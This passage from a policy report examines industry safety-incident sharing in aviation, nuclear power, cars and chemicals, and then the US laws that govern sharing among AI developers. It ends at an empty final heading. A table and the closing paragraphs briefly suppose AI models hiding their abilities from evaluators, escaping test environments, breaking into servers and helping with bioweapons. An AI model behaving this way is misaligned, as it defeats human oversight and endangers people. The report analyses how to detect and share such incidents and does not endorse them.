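Airlines can use a password-protected website to compare their own data with averages for similar airlines, but they cannot look up a named competitor. The FAA pays for the programme, yet most of its own safety inspectors cannot see the confidential data. In 2013 only about 70 accounts at the agency had access, according to *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

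Keeping inspectors out of ASIAS limits their oversight of airlines. Of the inspectors and analysts who knew about ASIAS, 74% told the auditors that seeing national trends would improve their oversight. The FAA had promised to share these trends by 2010, then postponed this to 2015. In a follow-up audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still had no access to them. An inspector whose airline is about to start flying an unfamiliar type of aircraft may therefore know less about that type's problems than the airline does. The FAA evidently accepts this because the airlines could stop contributing data at any time.

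The programme's averages reveal patterns but don't describe individual incidents. Airlines describe those to each other and to the FAA at InfoShare, a closed meeting held twice a year. The FAA doesn't give attendees copies of the slides. Airlines that haven't joined ASIAS can also attend. The meetings are older than ASIAS, which became part of them in 2007. Attendance has grown from more than 500 in 2013 to more than 1,300, by the count Nolen gave in *InfoShare Meeting, Baltimore, MD*, when he was acting head of the FAA. At the most recent meeting, in St Louis, federal investigators led discussions of a fatal accident at Washington's Reagan airport, according to the Airline Dispatchers Federation's *Aviation Safety InfoShare* (2026).

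Surprisingly, this works in a room of more than a thousand people, some of them from the regulator. American telecoms companies founded C2 ISAC partly because officials' presence made them cautious, and FS-ISAC moves its franker conversations into small circles. One difference is that the FAA has promised in advance to limit how it uses what it hears. In *InfoShare Works*, a speech to the meeting while he ran the agency, Huerta pledged that the FAA would remove names and not use what airlines disclosed against them. Another difference is that nearly everyone in the room is a safety professional who has probably made or investigated similar mistakes. If these differences explain why people speak openly, the size of the audience matters less than whether its members can harm the speaker.

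Airlines became more comfortable sharing data over time. By late 2011, 40 of them were contributing to ASIAS, at least twice as many as in August 2009. In *No Turning Back* (Rosenkrans, 2011), FAA officials said everyone had become much more confident that the data would stay confidential. The crash of a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo in February 2009 probably helped as well, because the FAA then publicly urged airlines to set up the reporting and flight-data programmes on which ASIAS depends.

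By then the remaining gaps in the data were due more to limits on equipment and staff than to a lack of trust. In January 2013, 39 of the 44 member airlines were supplying pilots' reports but only 24 were supplying flight data, and another 12 were waiting for MITRE to connect them. Some older aircraft couldn't record the data. One airline captured only 60% to 75% of its recordings because it had too few maintenance staff to download them.

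### What the airlines learned

Pooling incident records doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the pattern in them. In August 2006 a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed. Analysts later searched 5.4 million records, most of them in three government databases, and found 116 earlier events of the same kind. Nobody had been looking for them before the crash. An FAA official told Rosenkrans that probably no single airline's records would have shown more than one such event.

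ASIAS was supposed to fix that. Its first study examined needless cockpit warnings of nearby terrain at some mountain airports, which could teach pilots to ignore such warnings. Flight data showed where the warnings clustered, and radar records showed that controllers were directing aircraft along paths that triggered them. The industry adopted three safety measures as a result. An analysis of collision risk near Denver led to a new angled approach to one runway in 2022.

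ASIAS has had a smaller measured effect than its reputation suggests. Of the 76 safety measures that the joint government and industry safety team identified between 2007 and 2013, only five came from the confidential data. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but almost all of that fall happened before ASIAS began. A better argument for the programme is that accidents had become too rare to learn much from, so airlines needed another source of warnings.

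Protection for people who report incidents can also be applied too broadly. In January 2006 a mechanic in El Paso was killed while looking for an oil leak on a running engine. Within 24 hours, the two pilots who had been running the engine asked to have the accident handled under their airline's protected reporting programme. An FAA inspector complained that the programme had accepted it, which prompted an audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2009). Such programmes are meant for precursors to accidents, and the public may not tolerate them for long if they are also used to handle deaths confidentially.

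So far the airlines' main fears have not come true. After ten years of ASIAS, Business Aviation Insider, a trade association's magazine, reported that there had been no known security breach, that the data had led to no enforcement cases, and that no airline had left over privacy. The association was encouraging its members to join, so it had good reason to present the record favorably, but it would have been hard to hide an airline's punishment.

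### Nuclear power and the fear of someone else's accident

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 also followed a similar but less serious incident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant built by the same manufacturer, and the operators misread what was happening. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Eighteen months later, the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody had clearly warned the operators there, who also misread the signs, and part of the reactor core melted.

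The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of that year, and every company that runs a nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that INPO works because the utilities' fortunes are tied together. After Three Mile Island, each utility believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, so a careless operator at a distant plant was a threat to its own business.

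INPO goes much further than asking members for reports. It sends teams, which include staff borrowed from other utilities, to inspect each plant. The inspectors watch people at work, discuss their findings with the managers and grade the plant. INPO doesn't make the report or grade public, but at their annual conference the utilities' chief executives learn how each other's plants did. This is an unusually uncomfortable form of attributed sharing, and the executives can order repairs and replace managers.

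Insurance also gives utilities a financial reason to cooperate. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' mutual insurer, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs a utility money even if nobody outside the industry hears of it.

Peer pressure has limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little improvement. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then bluntly criticised the company's management to its board, and the chief executive soon left. Rees's account suggests that INPO persuades best when its members know that a regulator with the power to close plants backs it.

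INPO also began collecting accounts of events at individual plants and sending the lessons to the others. By 1982 this was working well enough for the regulator to endorse it, so members took at most about three years to start exchanging incident accounts regularly. Sharing was easier for them because plants already had to report many events to the regulator, which made the reports public. Telling other utilities about the same events therefore risked little further embarrassment.

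The lack of direct competition must also have helped. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies whose prices were set by state regulators. If a plant in Ohio had a stuck valve, the households it served couldn't switch to a utility in Pennsylvania. In Stein's model, firms can most easily keep sharing information when they have few customers in common, and these utilities had almost none.

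But a lack of rivalry only removes a reason to keep quiet, and busy managers still need a reason to write reports. The utilities weren't rivals in 1977 either, when the Davis-Besse warning failed to get through. Fear of a shared disaster seems to have motivated them to report. INPO also survived after several states opened electricity generation to competition in the late 1990s. That is encouraging, but it was a mild test, because a nuclear plant usually sells all the power it can produce at the going price and rarely needs to win a particular customer from another plant.

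Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much less common in the decade after INPO was founded. The regulator also tightened its rules and operators gained experience during those years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

### Carmakers pool data without confessing much

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) is a deliberate copy of ASIAS. According to its *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, wanted a faster way to learn whether new driver-assistance systems prevent crashes. No single disaster prompted the effort. NHTSA began talks with carmakers and MITRE in 2017, and the partnership formed in 2018 with six manufacturers, including direct rivals. Airlines took about ten years to get from first talks to agreed rules, so having a model to copy seems to have saved carmakers a lot of time.

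MITRE holds the data here too. The government pays all the costs, and carmakers can leave whenever they like. The regulator has one vote on the governing board, the same as each manufacturer, and the board acts only when everyone agrees. Requiring unanimity could easily deadlock a group, but it also means no carmaker can be outvoted on how its own data is used.

The carmakers contribute a list of vehicles and the safety features each had when it left the factory. The regulator contributes police reports of crashes. MITRE matches the two by vehicle identification number, and each carmaker receives the combined results and can compare its own vehicles with the average. Aukema, Berman and colleagues explain in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that MITRE produces a result only if it includes data from at least three manufacturers. With only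 two, either could work out the other's figures by subtracting its own from the total.

The first study covered 47 million vehicles. To measure the effect of automatic emergency braking, Aukema and colleagues needed to allow for how much each car was driven, which they didn't know. Instead, they used how often cars were hit from behind, because that depends on how much a car is on the road and hardly at all on its own brakes. Suppose that cars without the system run into the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind. If cars with the system do so only 51 times per 100, the system has cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49%.

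That estimate was for cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking, and it was adjusted for factors such as the driver's age and the weather. A warning alone cut crashes by 16%. The study detected no benefit from systems that brake for pedestrians, but a second study, released in January 2025 and covering 98 million vehicles, found that they cut crashes with pedestrians and other people outside a vehicle by 9%. A single manufacturer would have had too little data for some of these comparisons, so pooling gave the firms knowledge they had lacked.

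PARTS did so without asking any carmaker to explain a failure. The police had already recorded the crashes, and the equipment lists don't reveal design errors or near misses on a test track. Only the carmaker itself learns how its brakes compare with the average. PARTS therefore sits low on the ladder of sensitivity, despite the enormous amount of data. The first public results came out in November 2022, and seven years after PARTS was founded there was still no sign that members had started sharing incident accounts. They may never need to, since the partnership's purpose is to measure equipment.

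### Chemical companies trade accounts for access

In December 1984, a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety the following year. "Process safety" means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases rather than ordinary workplace injuries.

The centre later set up a database where companies record their own incidents and near misses without identifying details. Only participating companies can read it, and they are expected to contribute. Of the arrangements in these four industries, this is the closest to the reciprocal bargain in the economic models. It also resembles the Cyber Threat Alliance's quota, except that the chemical companies report on their own plants.

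The weakness is that each company chooses which incidents to submit. Rivals will not hear about a pump that overheated and was switched off in time unless the company reports it, so a firm could keep its access by submitting only its least embarrassing cases. It is unclear when companies began contributing regularly, or whether participants have had fewer accidents as a result.

### How long it took

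The table gives the dates for these programmes and for the cyber security groups. For the safety programmes, the technical data column covers pooled flight records or vehicle lists, which serve much the same purpose as indicators do for the cyber security groups.

| Group | Founding | Written rules | Regular exchange of technical data | Regular exchange of incident accounts | Time to sensitive sharing |
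|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS (individuals) | 1976 | By 1976 | Does not apply | 1976 | Under 3 months |
| INPO | 1979 | Not established | Not established | By 1982 | At most about 3 years |
| ASIAS and InfoShare | 2007 | 2007 | 2007, after a trial in 2006 | By 2011 | At most 4 years, or 13 to 17 from the first talks |
| FS-ISAC | 1999 | Not established | By 2011 | Mid-2000s to 2011 | 6 to 12 years |
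| IT-ISAC | 2000 | Not established | By 2020 | Not established | Unknown |
| Cyber Threat Alliance | 2014 | Not established | By 2017 | Not established | Unknown |
| C2 ISAC | 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Too early to say |
| PARTS | 2018 | Not established | By 2020 | No sign of it | Not reached |
| Chemical process safety centre | 1985 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Unknown |

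Among groups of companies, the known times range from three years or less to about twelve, but five of the nine rows have no figure. Counting from the founding date can also mislead. ASIAS's time looks short if counted from 2007, but by then airlines and the FAA had been negotiating for more than a decade, and airlines may already have been speaking frankly to each other at InfoShare. FS-ISAC was founded without a long negotiation, but its members then took years to open up. Counting from the first serious conversation, the airlines took at least as long as the banks.

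The faster cases shared three conditions. First, people had died or nearly died in an accident after another company had failed to share a warning, which made silence much harder to defend than it is after the theft of a customer database. Second, a failure at one company threatened the rest, because frightened passengers avoid flying and frightened voters want reactors closed, whereas a bank's breach might even send customers to its competitors. Third, the regulator already knew about many of the failures, or had promised not to punish people for admitting them, so giving an honest account added less risk.

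A neutral operator probably helps, but it isn't enough by itself. MITRE runs both ASIAS, for airlines, and PARTS, for carmakers, under similar rules, but only the airlines have gone on to exchange accounts of what went wrong. They do so even though they compete for the same passengers on the same routes. Competition may still partly explain why the airlines negotiated for so long when the utilities took three years, but the legal worries the airlines had to settle first seem a more likely cause.

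This evidence comes from only four groups with a usable date, and they differ from one another in half a dozen ways. With so few cases, almost any condition that the fast ones share could be a coincidence. The four are also all groups that eventually succeeded. The FAA's 1975 reporting scheme offered pilots a waiver of punishment but failed to win their trust within a year, and it is remembered mainly because NASA's system grew out of it. An industry whose first attempt failed and that had no NASA to turn to would probably not appear in the table.

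## Legal protection and its effect on sharing

Airlines spent about ten years settling legal worries before they pooled their flight data, and the security chiefs in Koepke's small survey ranked legal and privacy concerns above every other obstacle to sharing. If the law is the main obstacle, firms should share more when Congress protects them and less when the protection lapses. US antitrust agencies clarified the law in 2014, and Congress added legal protection in 2015 but has let it lapse twice since September 2025.

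### Two different fears

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal "per se", whatever the firms' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. An exchange of information usually falls under the rule of reason, but it can also serve as evidence of a secret deal on prices. Both the government and customers can sue, and a firm that loses to customers pays three times the damages. A company lawyer may therefore advise against sharing even when the chance of losing is small.

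The other fear is that somebody will use the information against the firm that supplied it. Bank A's account would record that contractors had no second login check and that the bank took eleven days to notice the break-in. Customers suing over their stolen records would want the account as evidence. A regulator might open an enforcement case based on it, and if the bank had sent it to a government agency, a journalist might request a copy under freedom of information law.

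Antitrust risk depends on whether a conversation affects competition, and neither a malicious address nor an account of what happened at a help desk has much to do with prices or output. The risk of lawsuits and enforcement, however, grows as the information becomes more sensitive. An antitrust exemption could therefore encourage firms to exchange indicators, such as malicious addresses, while doing little to encourage them to share accounts of incidents. When U.S. airlines hesitated to pool flight data, auditors recorded their legal worries, and antitrust wasn't among them.

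### The 2014 statement

In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, found that some firms hesitated to share threat information because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. That April the agencies issued a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A legal analysis on Mondaq explains that the statement covered technical material, such as indicators and defensive measures, but not prices, costs, customers or strategic plans.

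The statement described how two agencies intended to enforce the law, so it could not stop a customer or a state government from suing, although a court might find it persuasive. Its position was also not very new, since the Justice Department had said in 2000 that it would not challenge a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for power companies, to exchange cyber security information. Lawyers were still warning their clients about antitrust fourteen years later. Perhaps firms in other industries had not heard about that favourable opinion, or perhaps antitrust was a respectable excuse for firms that had other reasons to stay silent.

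The banks in FS-ISAC were regularly describing attacks to each other by 2011, before the statement was issued. Whatever held them back in the centre's early years, they overcame it without new legislation. However, banks have large legal departments and long experience with regulators, so firms in other industries may have needed more reassurance.

### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress passed the 2015 Act twenty months after the statement. It allows, but does not require, firms to share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other, sharing groups and government. Before sharing, a firm must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

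The Act defines an indicator much more broadly than a malicious address or file signature. It includes security vulnerabilities, ways of tricking a legitimate user into defeating a security control, and the harm an incident caused, including a description of the stolen data. Most of Bank A's story would qualify. It is less clear whether the Act covers the eleven-day delay, which is the kind of detail a firm would least like to reveal. The definition covers information "necessary to describe or identify" such things, and a cautious lawyer could argue that the bank's slowness is not necessary to describe the caller's trick.

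The protections depend on who receives the information:

| Protection | Sent to another firm or a private sharing group | Sent to the federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from antitrust law | Yes | Not needed |
| Bar on lawsuits over the act of sharing | Yes | Yes, through approved channels |
| Exemption from freedom of information requests | Not needed | Yes |
| Preservation of legal privilege | No | Yes |
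| Limits on use by regulators | No | Yes |

The law firm Wiley Rein adds, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), that the Act overrides conflicting state laws. It argues that this assurance let organisations share without fear of ruinous litigation.

That is true of litigation about the sharing itself. But the Act does not stop Bank A's customers from suing over the break-in, and they could ask a court for the account that Bank A sent to Bank B. Under the Act, attorney-client privilege survives when a bank gives a privileged document to the government, but the Act does not guarantee this when the recipient is a competitor. Congress dealt fairly thoroughly with antitrust between rivals, but it addressed the fear of regulators and plaintiffs mostly for firms that share with officials, which the telecoms companies in C2 ISAC wanted to avoid doing.

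The Act's effect is hard to see in membership figures. FS-ISAC grew quickly between January 2014 and August 2016, a period that includes both legal changes. But in November 2014 the council of federal bank regulators recommended that banks join, and that recommendation probably influenced small banks more than an antitrust clause did.

### What happened to the government's own channel

Since 2016, CISA, the US cyber security agency, has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a service that passes indicators between the computers of federal agencies, companies and sharing groups. It is free, contributors can stay anonymous, and firms that use it get the Act's protections for information they send to the government. If legal protection were enough to make firms contribute, AIS should have received many contributions.

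The service grew at first. An audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2020) found that both the number of participants and the volume of indicators had risen since 2016. The next audit (DHS OIG, 2022) found that the number of non-federal participants had risen another 13% during 2019 and 2020. Both audits found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the information's quality.

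The number of AIS participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, its lowest level since 2017, and the number of indicators shared fell by 93%, according to The Record's report on the following audit. A separate review by several inspectors general, summarised by MeriTalk, found that the department received 9,888,099 indicators through AIS in 2021 and only 809,844 in 2022. If the two counts measure roughly the same thing, nearly all of the fall in indicators happened between 2021 and 2022.

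The auditors attributed the decline in sharing largely to a single federal agency, which stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns. That agency had apparently supplied most of the material, and it had never needed protection from antitrust suits. Its departure can't explain why 168 other participants left, which the auditors blamed on CISA's lack of a strategy to recruit and keep contributors.

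The 2015 Act was in force and unchanged throughout the decline, so a lack of legal protection did not cause it. Like the Luxembourg platform, the service depended heavily on a few contributors.

AIS is a limited test of whether legal protection increases sharing, because it carries indicators, which firms are relatively willing to share anyway, and sends them through the government. Some companies may have moved to an ISAC or a commercial feed, so total sharing could have risen while AIS declined. Wiley Rein's lawyers say that organisations shared more over the decade and often relied on the Act when they did so, but they give no figures. According to another article on Mondaq, the joint review found that sharing under the Act had been adequate, although barriers remained.

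In September 2025, a few days before the Act was due to expire, CISA had still not decided what to do with the service after that, according to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

### When the protection lapsed

Congress had given the Act a ten-year life, which ended on 30 September 2025. What followed was a natural experiment, an event that changes one condition without any researcher having arranged it. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* and later news reports give most of the dates:

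| Period | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during the government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a temporary extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a third extension |

The first gap lasted about six weeks and the second only a few days. If the sharing system had depended on the Act, the first gap should have been long enough for someone to notice a collapse.

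Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reported that the law's lapse in autumn 2025 appeared to have had a limited effect on sharing. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, said a year after the original expiry that he had not seen "too much change". Both accounts are impressions. A platform that logs every submission could provide better evidence by comparing its counts for September and October 2025.

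The calm shows only how experienced sharers behave when they lose one of their protections for a few weeks and expect to get it back. Firms could guess that Congress would restore the Act. Senator Gary Peters introduced a bill during the shutdown that would have backdated the protections, and the February renewal did reach back to 30 September 2025, so firms that had kept sharing ended up covered. Members of established groups also still had their confidentiality agreements, software and contacts, and the antitrust agencies' 2014 statement did not expire with the Act.

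The alliance's rules also require its members to contribute, so Daniel would be among the last to see a decline. A hospital that had never shared anything might react differently. Daniel thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share, or from sharing more. That effect would be easy to miss, because nobody counts the organisations that never start sharing.

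The telecoms companies are a counterexample. Eight of them founded C2 ISAC in May 2026, when the Act had less than five months left to run. They are very large and had an urgent reason to act. Their history also weakens the claim that the Act made firms open. Wiley Rein credits the Act with enabling a stronger response to the Salt Typhoon espionage campaign, but C2 ISAC's founders said they had been holding back too much, in years when the Act was fully in force.

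Industry groups expect a long lapse to do more harm. In July 2026 several associations told House leaders that it would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse in which companies and agencies find and patch vulnerabilities (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). They said the administration also regarded the clearinghouse as dependent on the Act. In November, 35 groups asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). These groups have every reason to stress the danger because they want the law renewed, but Daniel's remark does apply to bodies like this clearinghouse, which doesn't have regular contributors yet.

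The obstacle in Congress is a demand about online speech, which has little to do with whether sharing works. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, told Roll Call that he would support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House voted 370 to 48 for the latest extension as part of a bill to fund the whole government, according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*. As of 23 November, the Act was still due to expire on 11 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Democrats will control the Senate by 56 seats to 44 from January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Paul will then lose his chairmanship, about three weeks after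 the Act is due to expire.

### Meetings between industry and officials

Companies lost a second legal protection for sharing in the same year. Since 2006, they had discussed infrastructure security with officials through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). US law normally requires committees that advise the government to meet in public and open their records. CIPAC was exempt from those requirements, as HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* explains, so a power company could privately describe a weakness to officials and other power companies. The Department of Homeland Security ended CIPAC with a notice on 12 March 2025, according to an archived CISA page.

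Its replacement came almost sixteen months later. The department's notice of 1 July 2026, which Rural Health Information Hub's *DHS* (2026) summarises, set up the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Its sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils advise the Secretary of Homeland Security through CISA's director. CISA says that ANCHOR-CI keeps the old body's best practices and will include a wider range of partners, according to HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*.

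The gap probably affected talks between industry and government more than talks between rivals, which didn't need CIPAC. It may also have pushed companies towards private groups, since C2 ISAC formed during the gap, although its founders gave other reasons. The episode shows firms deciding how frank to be that one administration can abolish an arrangement its predecessors took years to build.

### Why AI incidents may fall outside the Act

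Congress wrote the 2015 Act to protect computer systems from attack. The Act defines a "cybersecurity threat" as an unauthorised attempt to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or its data. Only some AI incidents fit that definition. The Act also excludes anything that merely breaks a consumer's terms of service. This makes it harder to tell whether the Act covers distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, because a company that distils a model may be an ordinary paying customer who ignores the contract, or it may use thousands of fraudulent accounts.

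In July 2026, two senators and two House members from both parties introduced a bill to fill the gap, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (S. 5105 and H.R. 9914). The table applies both texts to six kinds of incident. No court has ruled on any of them, so the answers are only probable.

| Incident | 2015 Act | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders steal a model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Covered | Covered if a hostile state benefits or another listed risk follows |
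| A model under test breaks into another company's servers | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| A Chinese firm distils a model through fake accounts | Disputed | Covered, most clearly if the Chinese state controls the firm |
| A model hides its abilities from evaluators | Probably not | Probably covered |
| A model gives a user real help with a biological weapon | Probably not | Covered |
| A chatbot encourages a user to harm himself | Not covered | Not covered |

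Experts disagree about how large the gap is. Just Security's contributors say that the 2015 Act does not cover current AI risks. Daniel told Roll Call that one could make a good argument that its definitions already cover much of what AI companies need, though he would like Congress to add distillation. If he is right, developers could already discuss the most dramatic incidents, in which a model attacks computers, with as much antitrust protection as banks have.

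Developers have also lost a more general source of guidance. In December 2024 the antitrust agencies withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had published in 2000. *The "Safety" Cartel*, by aicentral, reports that the FTC's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said this had "left millions of businesses in the dark". The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

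The loss of the old guidelines may matter less to the largest AI developers than it seems. The guidelines offered a "safety zone" to collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of a market, and the leading developers' combined share would almost certainly exceed that. They mainly lost an explanation of how the agencies would reason about a case like theirs.

### What the 2026 bill would do

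The bill's text, in U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists six risks that companies could work on together:

- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity they control, where this seriously threatens national security;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
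- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates one of the risks above;
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates one of those risks or benefits one of the four countries.

For these risks, the bill would let companies exchange information and assistance without telling anyone. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, but only after sending the Justice Department a written notice that describes the risk and the planned restriction. The notice would stay secret, and the bill requires neither a waiting period nor the department's approval.

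The protection is an affirmative defence, so a company can still be sued and must then prove that it qualifies. It would have to show that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a listed risk, and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct served any other aim. A company that receives information must use it only for security and have internal controls to keep it from, for example, the product team. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the listed risks overall, even if the companies meant well.

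The good-faith defence might not reassure a cautious lawyer. Proving good faith takes witnesses and internal emails, so a company could win its case and still spend years in court. The burden of proof also makes the defence harder to abuse, which is presumably why the sponsors included it. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, lists Google, the health sector's ISAC and a software trade association among the bill's supporters.

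The bill's larger limitation is that it deals only with antitrust. It does not protect legal privilege as the 2015 Act does, and it does not restrict how regulators may use an incident account. A company harmed by an escaped model could still sue the developer and demand whatever the developer had told its rivals. If developers stay silent because they fear this, the bill would not lead them to share.

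News reports show no committee vote on the bill since its introduction on 23 July. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Do AI developers need an exemption?

Contributors to Just Security say fear of antitrust law is a central factor deterring developers from working together on AI risks, though they acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries also matter. They are advocates for the proposal as well as experts, since they helped develop it through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. Part of their evidence comes from employees of leading developers, who say off the record that in-house lawyers often cite antitrust. The director of the FMF, the developers' information-sharing group, has said publicly that antitrust concerns kept members from discussing how to counter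 distillation.

The best argument for antitrust protection is that legal review is slow. A researcher who finds a flaw that may affect other companies' models wants to call a counterpart the same day. The Justice Department and the FTC will review a proposed collaboration on request, but this often takes months, and a busy researcher may drop the idea rather than wait for the lawyers. Guidance from the agencies would help, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states.

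Four current and former antitrust officials, from both parties, doubt that an exemption is needed. Ferguson said regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", a way for big companies to keep out smaller ones. Lina Khan, his Democratic predecessor, argued that existing law deals with dangerous products and has no exception for AI. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, suggested that existing rules could allow cooperation on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who led the department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. The first Mondaq article collects all four remarks, which date from September 2026.

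According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, Woodward added that any leading AI developer with a concern could have a meeting, and that none had asked for one. This weakens the view that antitrust is the main obstacle. A company that badly wanted to share incident accounts and feared only the Justice Department would presumably have asked to meet with it. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that some developers had approached both Congress and regulators by October, but they wanted a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

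Some developers were already talking to each other. According to Perfil, OpenAI's head of global policy said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety. Legal fears evidently don't stop all cooperation between the largest companies, but they could still stop a junior researcher or a start-up with one lawyer.

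Both sides may be right, because the officials are describing what the law forbids and the advocates are describing what lawyers advise when they have no clear guidance. The two sides disagree less about guidance than about an exemption, since Woodward said his department was considering updating the 2014 statement to cover AI. An update would be quicker than a statute, and the banks' history suggests that it might be enough for firms that already want to share. The experience with AIS suggests that neither an update nor a statute would do much for firms that don't.

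### Sharing an account and agreeing on a date

Much of the argument in late 2026 is about agreements to slow AI development, rather than about sharing incident information. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow development together, and asked the government for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Six days later, subscribers to four AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit shows that the threat from private plaintiffs is real. But the subscribers complain that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, and telling another developer how a test environment failed does not reduce the value of a subscription.

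Competitors who agree on when to release their products are limiting output, which courts may condemn without hearing the reasons. Safety is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement to slow development carries significant antitrust risk, and that existing safe harbours protect it only in part. Sharing an account of an incident doesn't restrain anyone, so it doesn't need a safety defence. The Mondaq analysis places incident reports, vulnerabilities and defensive techniques close to ordinary cyber security sharing, and release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation close to anticompetitive conduct.

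The same distinction matters when interpreting experts' opposition to an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most members of a panel of antitrust specialists rejected an exemption, and many wanted guidance instead. But the Chamber had asked them about companies that slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, so we can infer little from their answers about whether a developer may tell its rivals about a recent incident. Hanley and Rao (2026), who call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, were also writing about a slowdown.

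The sponsors may have made information sharing harder to pass by putting it in the same bill as coordinated product delays. A lawmaker who would readily let companies compare security failures might refuse to let them jointly postpone their products. The two would be simple to separate, because they are in different paragraphs of the bill and only the delays require notice.

Incident information and business plans are harder to separate in real conversations. A developer that tells its competitors that a model escaped from a test environment through a flaw in widely used software is describing an incident. If it adds that it has postponed the model's release by six weeks to fix the problem, it also reveals part of its plans. If a competitor replies that it will wait too, a plaintiff's lawyer could call the exchange an agreement. To repair their own test environments, the competitors need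 to know about the flaw, how the model found it and how to close it, but they don't need the release date.

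## What AI developers have shared with each other so far

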